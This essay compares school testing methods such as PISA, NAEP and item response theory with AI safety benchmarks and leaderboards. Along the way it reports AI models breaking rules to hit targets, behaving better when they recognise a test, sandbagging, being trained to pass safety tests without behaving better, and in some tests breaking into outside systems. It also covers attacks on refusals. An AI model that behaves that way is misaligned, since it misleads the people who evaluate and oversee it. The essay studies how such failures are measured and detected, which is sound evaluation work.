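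In *ODCV-Bench*, agents work towards a performance target in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them reach it. FeedBagel's summary, *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations*, reports that the 12 models broke the rules in between 1.3% and 71.4% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable, had the highest rate, but it came sixth of 24 in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Both results can be right because the two benchmarks test different conduct, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very different impression of the model depending on which it was.

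Arena's rankings also suggest that the most capable models may not be the safest. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude models took the first three places and the best OpenAI model was sixth, whereas OpenAI models had led on alignment in October. The rankings differ in date and in some of the models included, but Claude Opus 5.5 was in both, second for coding and sixth for alignment.

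A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with capability scores. A model needs some ability to recognize that a harmless-looking question is part of a plan to poison someone, and recognizing it makes the model safer. The correlation shows how much a safety score adds to what a capability score already predicts. Someone choosing between two equally capable models should look at the part of the safety score that capability doesn't predict. At a correlation of 0.72, the standard deviation of that part is still 69% of the standard deviation of the full safety scores, so two equally capable models can behave very differently.

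### Teaching a model to pass

Scores on safety tests can be inflated too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. The audits served as a check on the test score, as NAEP did for Kentucky and Texas.

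Other training generalised better. The researchers trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

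If a leaderboard reports only the score on the original test, readers can't tell these two kinds of training apart, because both can raise it. A teacher who drills the test at least leaves students able to do the drilled items, but a model that has learned to behave well only in scenarios like the test's may be no safer in any situation that matters to its users.

Public scenarios make such training easier. Petrova and Burden released theirs so that other researchers could check and extend the work. They made many of the scenarios with Bloom and Petri, two open-source tools from Anthropic, whose models came first, second and fourth. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained on these scenarios, and the benchmark did not exist when it built those models. But a company that looks for bad behaviour with particular tools will tend to fix what they find, so its models may do especially well on a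 benchmark made with the same tools. Gray Swan publishes safety results for 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private to prevent training on them.

### How test-takers respond to being tested

Some students don't try very hard on PISA because they get no individual marks. To measure how much this matters, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave high-school students in the United States and Shanghai 25 mathematics questions from old PISA tests. Just before starting, some students received $25, or a similar sum in Chinese currency, and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they missed. They had no time to study, so the money could change only their effort.

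The money raised the American students' scores substantially but made no difference in Shanghai. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort would have added 22 to 24 points to the US mathematics score in PISA 2012 and moved the country from 36th place to 19th. Part of the score gap between the two school systems therefore came from a difference in how seriously their students took the test.

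For AI safety, the main worry is that the test-taker behaves unusually well because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A staged scenario contains clues, such as an invented company with six employees or a secret document that turns up at just the right moment. A model that notices them might follow rules it would break in real use.

Researchers measured evaluation awareness in several ways in 2025 and 2026. Some asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, which the best models did far better than chance. Others counted how often a model mentioned testing in its written reasoning, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A few altered a model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests and checked whether it behaved worse, which it sometimes did.

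UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made its own scenarios more realistic and found that models, when asked, could still reliably distinguish them from ordinary use. This shows that the models can recognize tests, but it doesn't prove that they changed their behaviour as a result, just as a student who knows that an exam is unimportant may still work hard on it.

*Pressure Reveals Character* includes evaluation awareness among its 37 behaviours, and models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on it. This is weak reassurance, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would also do well on a test for that behaviour. To detect such a model, someone has to compare how it behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use.

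Arena makes this argument for its own approach. IT之家 quotes the company as saying that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Arena sells evaluations, so it benefits if people believe this. Real sessions do contain fewer artificial clues that a test is under way, but they also offer fewer opportunities for dangerous behavior. Most users want a spreadsheet or a website, and a model that would sabotage a safety project has no chance to do so in those sessions.

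Like score inflation, evaluation awareness distorts a ranking most when it affects some models more than others. A model could then rank first because it is good at spotting tests.

### Failures too rare to appear

A model can pass every scenario in a benchmark and still do something terrible once in 10,000 conversations. If each of $n$ independent trials has a chance $p$ of failure, the chance that no failure appears is

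$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1/10,000 and $n$ = 904, the number of scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character*, this is 91%. The table also shows values for 30,000 trials and for 3,300, which is roughly the number each model would have had if Arena had divided its 90,000 sessions equally.

| Failure rate | No failure in 904 trials | No failure in 3,300 trials | No failure in 30,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
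| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 72% | 5% |
| 1 in 47,000 | 98% | 93% | 53% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which a model broke into outside systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A fourth incident turned up later in transcripts the search had missed. The rate applies only to tests of this kind, and ordinary use could be much safer. But at that rate, a product with a million sessions a day would produce about 21 such incidents every day.

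Few people would care if a country's PISA sample missed one student in 10,000, because one student barely changes the mean. The mean is a sensible way to summarize how well a school system teaches, but a poor way to summarize how much harm an AI agent might do. A model that scores 5 out of 5 in 903 scenarios and 1 in another, where it helps plan a murder, still averages 4.996.

Running the same scenarios more often helps less than the formula suggests, because the runs are not independent. In Arena's agent safety test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied with harmful requests in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once in five tries for 95% of the requests. 凤凰网 reports that the actual figure was 68.3%. The model refused some requests every time and seldom refused others, so we would learn less from a sixth try at the same request than from a first try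 at a new one.

The five-try figure is still more useful than the single-run figure if the danger comes from a persistent user, because an attacker needs only one success. Across all 15 models, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 15% in single runs to 28.8% over five tries. On a capability leaderboard, though, counting a success in any of five attempts would make the models look more capable than they are.

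### When a developer wants a low score

Developers want a high score on most leaderboards, but they may prefer a low one when a test measures dangerous abilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score on such a test may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release, and it may alarm regulators. A school would face a similar temptation if it received extra money whenever its pupils did badly.

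When a lower score counts as safer, all the methods of raising a score can be reversed to lower it. A school that wanted a low mean would excuse its best students, and a developer could leave out the tasks its model does best. The developer could also choose the lowest effort setting, give the model few tools or stop it early. Nobody would need to falsify a result, because a low score from a weak test looks much like a low score from a thorough one.

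The model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Pressure Reveals Character* found almost no sandbagging, although a model that hides an ability well would be hard to catch. The American students in Gneezy's experiment also scored below their ability, but simply because they had no reason to try.

A low score can also mean either that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. In the second case, the model is safe only while its refusals hold. Gray Swan tests refusals by attacking them, and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons failed in 1.4% of single attempts, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The underlying ability matters more for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

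Developers sometimes want a high score, even on dangerous abilities. Companies pay for models that find security flaws, so a high hacking score can help sell a model. The same result may appear as a selling point in a launch announcement and as a risk in a safety report, which gives a developer reasons both to raise the score and to lower it. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability before they can interpret a low score.

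### What a safety ranking is good for

Bad safety results are easier to trust than good ones, because a model has few reasons to behave worse when it is being tested. If it often helps with fraud in a test, a company that deploys it without further safeguards should expect problems. The exact rate is a weaker guide to what will happen in ordinary use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that many of the most worrying results come from staged stress tests rather than ordinary interactions, so Gemini 3 Pro's 71.4% on *ODCV-Bench* does not mean that it breaks rules in most office jobs.

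On the same 735 requests in Arena's agent safety test, Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Sampling error on the higher figure is under 2 percentage points, so luck can't explain a 40-point gap. Someone choosing an open-weight model for an agent that strangers will use has good reason to prefer Inkling, at least until a new test contradicts this result.

Results for separate behaviours can be more useful than the overall rank. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, average marks for privacy protection ranged from 1.22 for Mistral Large 3 to a perfect 5.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A hospital would care about those marks more than any others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top-ranked model, got 4.88 for safety but only 4.03 for robustness to attack, so a buyer who chose it would know to add protection against attacks.

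## Which methods of building and scoring tests would carry over to AI?

A hospital that chooses a model for its privacy scores assumes that the test scenarios measure how well a model protects privacy. School testers have long had methods for checking such assumptions and for updating a test while still being able to measure trends in scores. AI researchers have tried several of these methods, with mixed results.

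### Stating what the test measures

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect it. In their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME) ask test makers to define the construct explicitly and to show that the test works for the population that will take it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that they know of no widely adopted equivalent for building AI benchmarks.

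School testers usually begin with a framework, a public document that sets out which skills the test covers and how much each one counts. MMLU shows why the weights matter. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average across questions, and nobody has given a reason for the difference.

Stating a test's construct also lets outsiders check whether the test measures it. bAbI, an older set of language exercises, includes a task on basic deduction. A typical item gives the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, followed by the question "What is Emily afraid of?" *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an analysis that grouped these items by which models got them right. If the task measured only deduction, an item's answer should not affect its group.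 But every item with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all the "wolf" items fell into another. Part of a model's score therefore came from which animals it tended to name.

The same analysis produced more favorable results for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU meant to require more reasoning. The main differences between models on it seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects, although the researchers relied on GPT-5 to suggest what each kind was.

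### Secret items and fresh ones

PISA keeps its items secret and rotates them from a large pool, which makes coaching harder. Replacing released items also helps, unless the new items are close copies of the old ones, as they were in Texas.

AI testers already use both safeguards. Gray Swan keeps its safety items private, and GSM1k consists of newly written mathematics problems, on which some models did worse than on older ones. But test items are harder to keep secret from an AI developer than from a school. A student leaves a PISA session with a vague memory of some items, while a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers could store the full text of every item.

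Rotating the items slows this down. Suppose a tester has 1,000 items and gives each new version of a model a random 50. If the developer keeps every item, it has 5% of the pool after one test and about 64% after 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰), whereas it would have the whole pool after one test if each version took all 1,000. The tester still needs a steady supply of new items or an enforceable promise from the developer not to store the old ones.

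It also makes the percentage of correct answers unfair, because one model may draw easier items than another.

### How item response theory works

PISA avoids this unfairness with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. With $a = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula behind Arena's ratings, with an item in place of the second model.

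The table shows three invented items and two models, one at $\theta = -1$ and the other at $\theta = 1$.

| Item | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium difficulty, high discrimination (b = 0, a = 1.5) | 18% | 82% |
| Medium difficulty, low discrimination (b = 0, a = 0.5) | 38% | 62% |
| Very hard, high discrimination (b = 3, a = 1.5) | 0.2% | 5% |

The software uses only the record of which models got which items right. It estimates the values of $a$, $b$ and $\theta$ that best fit that record, so two models can get comparable scores even if they took different items.

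*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage of correct answers can also get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two items like the one in the first row and two like the one in the second. Model A solves only the first pair and model B only the second. Both score 50%, but the most likely ability is about 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B. This difference makes sense if the first pair separates strong models from weak ones, but it would be unfair if those items separate models only because some developers trained on them. The formula gives the same estimates in either case.

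### Finding items with the wrong answer

If stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones, its answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They used a formula with two more parameters:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

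The floor $c$ allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling $d$ is the chance that even an extremely strong model gives the official answer. For each item, the researchers compared how well the formula fit with $d = 1$ and with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ fit better, stronger models were less likely to give the official answer, and the researchers flagged the item as suspect.

Of the 200 items the formula ranked as most suspicious, 190 (95%) had a wrong key. In one, the reply marked as better said that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. GPT-5.4, not a person, decided which keys were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models. Simply looking for items where the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key worked almost as well, finding 183 errors in its top 200.

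Of the 874 suspect items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer. The other 166 or so were sound items that strong models tended to miss, so automatically deleting every suspect item would raise those models' scores. The method is best used to decide which items people should check first. That could have saved time in the search for SWE-bench's flawed tasks.

Wrong answer keys can help reveal contamination, because a student who reproduces the mistakes in a key has probably seen it. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel also allow for a less direct explanation, that the developer tuned the model too closely to this benchmark.

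### Replacing hundreds of items with ten

Item response theory can also shorten a test. Statisticians measure how much an item reveals about ability with its information:

$$I = a^2 P (1 - P)$$

An item is most informative about ability when its outcome is uncertain. For a model at $\theta = 0$, the first item in the earlier table has an information value of 0.56 and the second has 0.06, so one item like the first gives about as much information as nine like the second. An adaptive test can use this measure to pick the most informative item at its current estimate of the test-taker's ability.

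In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They estimated the items' properties from three-quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest. About ten well-chosen items were enough to predict the full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%.

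A short test has the same faults as the full benchmark it is based on. If contamination has inflated the benchmark score, a ten-item version will predict the inflated score. Ten items are also too few to reveal rare failures. An adaptive test uses its most informative items most often, so a developer would see those first.

The same statistics can expose some kinds of sandbagging, because a model that fails easy items while solving hard ones produces an improbable pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible, either in one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. If 10 models in 1,000 were sandbagging, it would flag about 8 of them and 99 that were not. The check could miss a model that underperformed equally on every item, and an auditor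 would need an earlier result for comparison to detect this.

### Are there enough models to calibrate a test?

PISA has hundreds of thousands of test-takers, while a large study of AI models has one or two hundred. If half of 100 independent models solve an item, the standard error of that success rate is 5 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 students.

The models aren't independent, either. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which came from a few originals. If 100 models belong to families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 unrelated models. Land and Bikel dealt with this by leaving out near-duplicates, so no two models in their study had results with a correlation above 0.78.

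Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that running one model many times makes the record of its answers more precise but does not add test-takers. They propose using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates of item properties more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. However, some developers don't reveal these probabilities, and models that reason before answering may not produce them in a usable form.

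With so few models, luck can make an item look better than it is, just as it favours the best of 27 variants on Arena. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. When the researchers added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the items kept 68%.

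Item response theory is more useful for some AI purposes than for others. Its estimates are good enough for choosing suspicious items to check, since a mistake wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Short tests also work fairly well for new models that resemble those used to calibrate them, although it would be wise to run the full test occasionally. The estimates are a weak basis for claims about exactly how hard a single item is.

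### When one score hides several abilities

The formula above assumes that one ability explains a model's results on every item, which seems to be wrong for safety tests. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked suspicious, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark would partly cancel out if averaged.

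Even a single benchmark can mix abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests from a well-known safety suite. Nearly all models passed nearly everything in three of the sets, which left only the fourth, HarmBench, to study. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

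The researchers hid some of the results of 81 models and tried to predict them. A formula that gave each model a separate ability for each kind of request assigned the true outcome a typical probability of 77%. The best formula with only one ability per model assigned it 72%, and the ordinary two-parameter version assigned it 63%.

The researchers also looked for items on which equally able models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed differently. School testers use such checks to find items that favour one group of students. The researchers found a few, but most of the differences disappeared when they matched models on the same kind of request. With only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, the check could easily have missed some items.

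*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) makes the opposite case, that one ability may dominate language models' results in a way that would be unusual in people, because the models all begin by learning to predict internet text. This is plausible for knowledge questions, and the paper tests it on five MMLU subjects. It is less plausible for safety, because developers train refusals separately and differ in how strict they want them to be. Testers can answer the objection that one score hides several abilities by including several in the formula and publishing a score for each, as PISA does for its subjects. But they would then have to estimate more numbers from the same few models.

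### A warning from the reading tests of 1986

When testers replace items, they usually keep some old ones. If students do as well on the repeated items as earlier students did, the two groups are about equally able, and any difference in scores on the other items comes from the items themselves. This method, called linking, depends on the repeated items being as hard as before.

Reading scores on NAEP, the American national test, fell steeply between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but not among 13-year-olds. NAEP's director told Education Week that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Officials delayed the results and even considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, as a possible cause. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues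 (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling and scaling but could not establish the cause.

A panel of experts blamed the decline in scores on changes in the test, which was given 22 days earlier in the school year and asked more questions about students' backgrounds. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, insisted that the decline was real and suspected that the move away from phonics had caused it. The rest of the panel doubted that teaching could have changed so much in two years.

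NAEP settled most of the argument in 1988 by giving samples of students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had slipped only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large drop reported for 1986 probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. Zwick (1992) also mentions changes in the order of items in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*. The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure" (quoted in Rothman, 1990, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*).

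A small disturbance is enough to cause such an error. Suppose students are as able as before, but a new position in the booklet makes every repeated item harder by 0.2 on the ability scale. On an item with $a = 1$, a success rate of 50% would fall to 45%. The linking calculation treats the item as unchanged, so ability appears to fall by 0.2. If a standard deviation is 100 points, as on PISA, that is 20 points, or about a year's learning.

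NAEP settled on running two tests. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the long-term test allows direct comparisons back to the early 1970s, while the main test has its own, shorter trends. The two sets of trends don't quite match where they overlap.

### Linking benchmarks through models

AI benchmarks have the same problem when testers change the scaffold, the prompt or the way they extract an answer. Llama 4 Scout gained 7 points on an index only because the tester accepted a new phrasing. But unlike NAEP, which could not retest the nine-year-olds of 1984, AI testers can give the new test to old models, as Epoch AI did with key models after it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified. This works only while the old models remain available, so retiring them makes past results harder to compare.

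The Epoch Capabilities Index does a kind of linking on a larger scale, combining 41 benchmarks with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The benchmarks are connected by models tested on more than one of them. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and a new model tested only on the second can still be placed on the common scale. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

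In Epoch's explanation, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table gives their expected scores. The first two rows come from Epoch, and the other two follow from its formula.

| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level much better than WeirdML does. But it hardly separates models with overall scores as high as those of Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-6 Astra (166). An index therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks, and each new one needs enough models that have also taken the old ones.

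The link depends on the accuracy of the scores behind it. If some developers train for one of the connecting benchmarks, their models appear more capable, and the other benchmarks used to test those models appear harder. The index also assumes one general ability, although Epoch's separate scores put Fable ahead in software engineering and Astra ahead in mathematics. Linking carries over to AI well enough for broad comparisons across years, but it is much less reliable for interpreting a two-point gap between current models.

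### Should the result on every item be public?

Most of these checks need a table of which model got which item right. Testers produce this table whenever they run a benchmark but usually publish only the average. "AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases", a position paper from April 2026, calls for routine publication of the items, the test conditions, the models' answers and the individual scores. The same researchers also built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

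One of their examples is MMLU-Pro, which experts had reviewed before its release. The researchers calculated how strongly success on each item correlated with the score on all the others. Some items still separated strong models from weak ones poorly, and many had become easy for the 72 recent models in the analysis, but an average score doesn't reveal either problem.

Developers could train on published items, which is a reason to keep them secret. The position paper nevertheless argues that developers need to know what is in a benchmark to filter it out of their training data, and that outsiders need the answers to check for contamination. Publishing helps with honest developers but does less to stop dishonest ones. The paper also suggests compromises: keeping some items back, giving access only to approved researchers, or publishing everything after a fixed delay.

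A partial release might often be enough. If testers published a table showing which questions each model got right or wrong, with the questions identified only by number, outsiders could recalculate the ranking, estimate its margin of error and pick out suspicious questions. But they could not learn what was wrong with those questions. The problem with bAbI, for example, became clear only when researchers looked at the answers.

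Keeping a random half of the items secret also helps detect contamination, because a model that has trained on the public half should score higher on it than on the secret half. With 500 items in each half and a score of about 80%, the difference would need to be around 5 percentage points to be statistically significant, so smaller amounts of contamination could go unnoticed.

### One scale for people and machines

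Item response theory's estimates depend on which test-takers are in the data, a drawback that matters more for AI than for schools because new models constantly change that group. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating what each item demands. Its 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and run from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with agreement averaging 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

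A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and solved 62% of the items used to estimate this. Filling the test with copies of the hardest items would lower the model's score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The 15 models in the study are now old, but the ratings predicted success on individual new tasks better than the study's other methods did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

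These levels do not say how a model compares with people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to add that. They want each level to correspond to a share $p$ of the world's population that could solve the item:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

If $B$ is 10, each step up means a tenth as many people would succeed. The human data include 64 text-only items from PISA 2009. Since nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, the researchers used language models to estimate the world's success rate from the rate in a known group.

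In a check of the method, language models predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate. On TIMSS, the international mathematics and science test, the models' average error was 12 to 16 points. Their TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the TIMSS figures worse.

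Generalizing from PISA to the whole world is a much larger step, and nobody can check it because PISA has no data on adults or on teenagers who have left school.

The steps also differed in size between scales. $B$ was about 32 for task length and about 5 for knowledge, so level 3 would mean one person in 33,000 on the first scale and one in about 130 on the second. Without a correction, a chart that shows a model at level 3 on both would be badly misleading.

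### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Sühr and colleagues object in principle to treating AI scores on human tests as measures of human traits. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Comparing people's scores with models' scores formally requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same amount of a trait should be equally likely to give each answer. Researchers can test this by checking whether the answers to different items go together in the same way in both groups. Similar averages are weak evidence of invariance. On a personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, half the statements may be reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answers 4 to everything then gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones,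 for an average of 3. That falls within the range of average trait scores in one sample of people, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

The same problem affects exams. A person who passes the bar exam probably also knows not to invent court cases, so examiners needn't test for it, but a model may pass and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

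Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and the reverse. Zhou and colleagues note that models have solved college-level mathematics while struggling with some basic arithmetic. Romero and colleagues respond that human and AI errors do tend to correlate when difficulty is measured well. That still leaves many exceptions, which users may run into.

I think the objection is decisive against a phrase like "human-level reasoning" when a human test is the only evidence. It is much weaker against the other methods. Item response theory, linking and checks of construct validity can all use items written for AI and data from AI models, and Sühr and colleagues themselves want tests of that kind. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but warn that a benchmark may measure different things even in two models, for example if one has had extra training in law.

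The general scales are more trustworthy than the attempt to fit them to humanity, because the scales have been checked against models' success on new tasks. The same kind of check could justify some trust in an exam written for people. For the bar exam, researchers would have to show that models with higher marks also do better on real legal work, including citing cases that exist.

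## Who enforces the rules in school testing, and who could do so for AI?

A well-designed test can still produce a misleading ranking if participants ignore its rules. Catalan schools excluded more students than PISA allows, and a review by outside experts kept the region's scores out of the international tables. Every PISA participant goes through such a review. AI leaderboards also have rules, but each operator writes and applies its own.

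### How the OECD decides whether to accept a result

The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) set the rules before the test. The final version is dated 7 January 2025, and the first pupils in England sat the test the following month. The PISA Governing Board, where governments are represented, endorses the standards. Outside contractors then draw the sample of schools, or check it if a country draws its own. Each country's national centre picks the students within each school, normally with software the contractors supply.

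At least 85% of the selected schools must take part, and at least 80% of the selected students in them. A school counts only if more than a third of its selected students take the test. If a school refuses, the country can use one of that school's two replacements.

Replacements are a weaker solution than they look, because a willing school may differ from an unwilling one in ways that no list of schools records. The OECD therefore demands a higher final rate from countries that rely on them heavily. The OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) gives the formula. If $r$ is the percentage of originally selected schools that agreed, the percentage needed after replacement is

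$$85 + \frac{85 - r}{2}$$

A country that starts below 65% can't reach an acceptable rate through replacements. The 2022 results fit this formula. The first two columns of figures come from the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)*, and the last follows from the formula.

| Missed the school standard in 2022 | Original schools taking part | After replacement | Needed after replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
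| United States | 51% | 63% | Too low to repair |
| Hong Kong | 60% | 80% | Too low to repair |
| New Zealand | 61% | 72% | Too low to repair |
| Netherlands | 66% | 90% | 94.5% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Canada | 81% | 86% | 87% |
| Chinese Taipei | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The Netherlands failed with 90% because it had needed so many replacements.

A country can meet both thresholds and still miss many students. If 85% of schools and 80% of their students take part, the test reaches only 68% of eligible students (0.85 × 0.80). If the missing 32% would have scored 30 points lower on average than those tested, the mean is almost 10 points too high before any correction by weighting. For exclusions at the 5% limit to produce the same error, the excluded students would have to score nearly 200 points lower.

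During the testing period, monitors visit schools to check whether staff follow the procedures. In 2022 they visited an average of 15 schools per country, according to the OECD. If one school in ten broke the rules, 15 random visits would include at least one such school 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵), though the monitor would still have to notice the violation. In the 2025 round, the contractors employed the monitors, but each country's project manager nominated them.

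A country that misses a response threshold has to analyse whether the missing schools or students were likely to differ from those tested, for example by comparing the two groups' results in national exams. The analysis goes to the PISA Adjudication Group, which consists of the Technical Advisory Group (outside experts on testing) and the Sampling Referee. The group considers all of a country's failures together and allows for events such as a strike or a pandemic. It can recommend that the OECD accept the data, publish them with a warning or leave them out.

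The Governing Board makes the final decision on data with technical anomalies. If the board decides against a country, that country may still use its results at home, as Spain's education ministry did with Catalonia's.

A government can also withdraw its own data, but only before it gets access to other countries' data. So it can pull out because its own results look bad, but it must decide before it knows where it ranks.

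### Which countries lost their place in the tables

The OECD has used its strongest sanction against large countries. It left the United Kingdom out of the main comparisons in 2003, when about 64% of the originally selected schools took part, just under the 65% minimum, and too few pupils did.

Malaysia had a similar problem in 2015. Only 51% of its originally selected schools counted as taking part, so the OECD kept the country out of the main rankings. Malaysia's ministry had also given the sampled students PISA-style exercises, but the OECD based its decision on the response rate.

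In 2022 the American rate for original schools was 51% too, and the OECD published the American results with an asterisk. The OECD's *Mindsets, attitudes and learning* explains that countries with serious failures could previously be excluded from the main part of the report, but that in 2022 the OECD kept every country in because of the pandemic. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) adds that the OECD had accepted some minor violations in advance, so that countries wouldn't pay for a test without knowing whether their results would count.

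That was a reasonable concession during a pandemic, but it left readers with very uneven results. The Adjudication Group put warnings on the results of 13 countries, economies and regions. For five of them, including Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, good analyses showed that low response rates had probably biased the scores. For the other eight, including the United States and Denmark, the evidence could not rule out bias. The tables marked both groups with the same asterisk, so a country gained nothing there by finding out how biased its score was.

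All sixteen participants that exceeded the limit on exclusions that year kept their places, eight with a warning, seven without one, and Ukraine with a special note.

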